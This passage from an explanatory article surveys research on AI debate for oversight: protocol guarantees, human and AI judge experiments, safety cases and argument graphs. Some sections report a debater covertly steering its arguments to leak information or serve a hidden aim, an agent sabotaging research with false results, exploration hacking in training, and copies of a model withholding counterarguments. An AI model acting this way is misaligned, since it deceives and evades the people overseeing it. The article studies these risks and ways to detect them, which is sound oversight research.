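*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random to examine next, with more important subclaims more likely to be picked.

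One example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't really support it, so her opponent Bob would find one about a quarter of the time by checking a paper at random. If Alice says that only 50 support it, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. He can instead object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

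When Alice's original answer is wrong, one run of the debate catches her with probability at least:

1 / ρᵈ, where d is the number of times the debate narrows

With ρ = 4 and three rounds of narrowing, the chance of catching her in a single run is 1/64. It takes 191 runs to catch her with 95% probability, but checking everything could mean examining 99³ claims, nearly a million.

Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters in this protocol, whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each question. Under prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on these problems if it learns about human judgement only by asking the judge questions. This limit applies to each argument, which is why they call their protocol "instance-optimal".

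The result implies that a bad reply is harder to find when a recommendation faces many objections. R passes only if all three replies hold, so ρ is 3, and a random check finds a single bad reply a third of the time. With 30 objections, each needing its own reply, ρ would be 30 and the check would find the bad reply one time in 30. An adviser can be more confident of a conclusion supported by many independent pieces of evidence than of one that depends on 30 separate replies.

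### Honest arguments with a hidden purpose

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict through true statements can influence the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with several different arguments. It can choose, order and word them to serve a second aim unrelated to the question.

In a model based on doubly-efficient debate, one debater reports a probability in each round, and the other can challenge it. The judge overrules a report only if it is clearly wrong, so a debater can shift its reports slightly without losing. If the direction of the shift depends on some hidden fact, the transcript gradually reveals that fact. Each round reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

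In the bridge example, a system might defend the closure truthfully but always choose arguments that mention the age of the gauges, because its maker sells new ones. Even if every argument were sound and R deserved to pass, the owner might come away wanting to replace the gauges. Turning the transcript into a graph would remove the effects of order and wording, but the system would still have chosen which arguments to include.

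Holland and colleagues suggest checking for consistent discrepancies over a series of rounds. This catches a steady bias too small to notice in a single round, but it makes more work for the judge. The transcript could still reveal something else.

### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out what a safety case would need if debate were the main reason to trust an AI system. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

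The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low after the system goes into use.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The first claim fails if a model avoids good strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. The second claim depends on solving the obfuscated arguments problem and on human judges usually rewarding correct answers. To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues limit their sketch to an agent in an offline data centre that the developers regularly reset, and exclude questions about values.

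The authors do not think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also criticises AI safety cases in general for departing from practice in older safety-critical industries, where a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life instead of justifying the system after its developers have built it.

The limit to low-stakes uses matters when testing advice. A low error rate over thousands of research questions gives little assurance about a single recommendation to demolish a bridge, where one mistake could cause serious harm.

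### Experiments with human and AI judges

These theories assume that judges can recognise a good reply. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in October with 507 people and several AI models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

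For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, which could be true or false. The table shows the share of correct answers. The AI judges in the table were not told what to believe beforehand.

| Judge and method | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | no |
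| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

People improved a lot, but their final score was still not high. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92, and someone guessing would get 53 or more about one time in eleven. The human judges were also still much less accurate than most of the models, which knew more about the subjects to begin with. The experiment supports the claim that debate helps people change wrong opinions, but it doesn't show that people judge better than AI models.

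The more relevant test for AI judges is whether debate corrects them when they start out wrong. Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false general belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debates. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, but its accuracy rose from 3.5% to only 20.2%.

When several people judged a debate separately and then voted, with more weight for confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Among identical AI judges, discussion could do harm, because judges in the minority tended to give way to the majority, more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In groups that mixed different models, this pattern reversed.

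*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, August 2026) reports similar limits for a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, which took the roles of sceptic, advocate and expert. All three read the same text, argued for two rounds about whether it supported a claim, and voted by fixed rules. Over six collections with 1,950 examples, the panel scored between 8.5 points better and 4.4 points worse than a single AI judge. It was clearly better on two collections and clearly worse on one, and the other three results were inconclusive.

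These differences do not isolate the effect of debate, because the single judge was a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. When Ji used a stronger single judge on the collection with the largest gain, the panel did 1.3 points worse than the judge. Evidence from within the panel is more informative. Second-round arguments were mostly close to what the agents had already said. Rewriting the agents' instructions helped a little, but the panel got 49 of 120 test examples wrong under every version.

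Giving the critic access to other documents, or using a different model, is likely to help more than adding another round of debate. If three copies of a model are given the strain data but not the maintenance log, they cannot discover that the technicians recalibrated the wrong gauge.

Other recent results are more favourable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that a critic helps a weaker judge check a stronger model's answer on tasks whose answers can be verified. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two sides work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check, and reports an average gain of 12.9% in judges' accuracy.

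Older experiments suggest that the results vary because debate seems to help most when the debaters have information the judge lacks. The 2018 proposal included one experiment, in which an AI judge tried to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. The second figure fell to 74.4% if the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to an answer in advance. In 2023 and 2024, Michael, Khan and their colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Carro and colleagues note that in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the benefit was much less consistent when the debaters had no such private information.

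### Keeping a graph of the debate

Suppose two AI systems debate R, and the critic opens by arguing that the code requires two inspections (P1). The defender answers that an emergency clause waives the second inspection (P2), and the critic has no reply. The judge rules in favor of R. Neither debater raised D1 or A1, and nothing in the transcript shows that they are missing.

A graph can keep a record of such objections if the owner organises the debates around it:

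1. Before the debate, ask the critic to list every objection it can find. Add them all to the graph.
2. Hold a separate debate on each objection, so that the critic's choice of opening doesn't decide the result.
3. Add every new argument, and have someone other than the debaters check the arrows.
4. When a debate stops, ask both sides whether they had more to say. Mark a branch that ran out of turns as unfinished.
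5. Compute the grounded labelling, and start the next debates from the unfinished branches.

R is rejected even though its defender won the debate, because D1, P1 and A1 are on the list and only P1 has been answered. Two more debates can add D2 and A2, and R then passes. If the critic instead chose one of the three objections at random in each debate, covering all three would take 5.5 debates on average.

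The graph also splits the judge's task into smaller ones. A person who can't follow a long debate about bridge safety may still be able to say whether a certificate issued in March answers the objection that there was no certificate. Different people can judge different arrows, and correcting a mistake about one arrow doesn't require a new debate about the rest.

However, an argument can survive in the graph even if its premises are false. If both systems rely on a maintenance log that is wrong about gauge 4, D2 will survive every debate until somebody checks the gauge.

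Buhl and colleagues worry that a model might hold back good counterarguments that it doesn't want people to know about, and two copies of one model might both do so. The graph would then look the same as if those counterarguments didn't exist. The owner can test the critic by giving it a recommendation with a serious flaw that the owner already knows about. A critic that fails to mention the flaw should not be the only one to examine R. One that does mention it may still withhold others, so the owner should also ask a person with no stake in the closure to look for objections.
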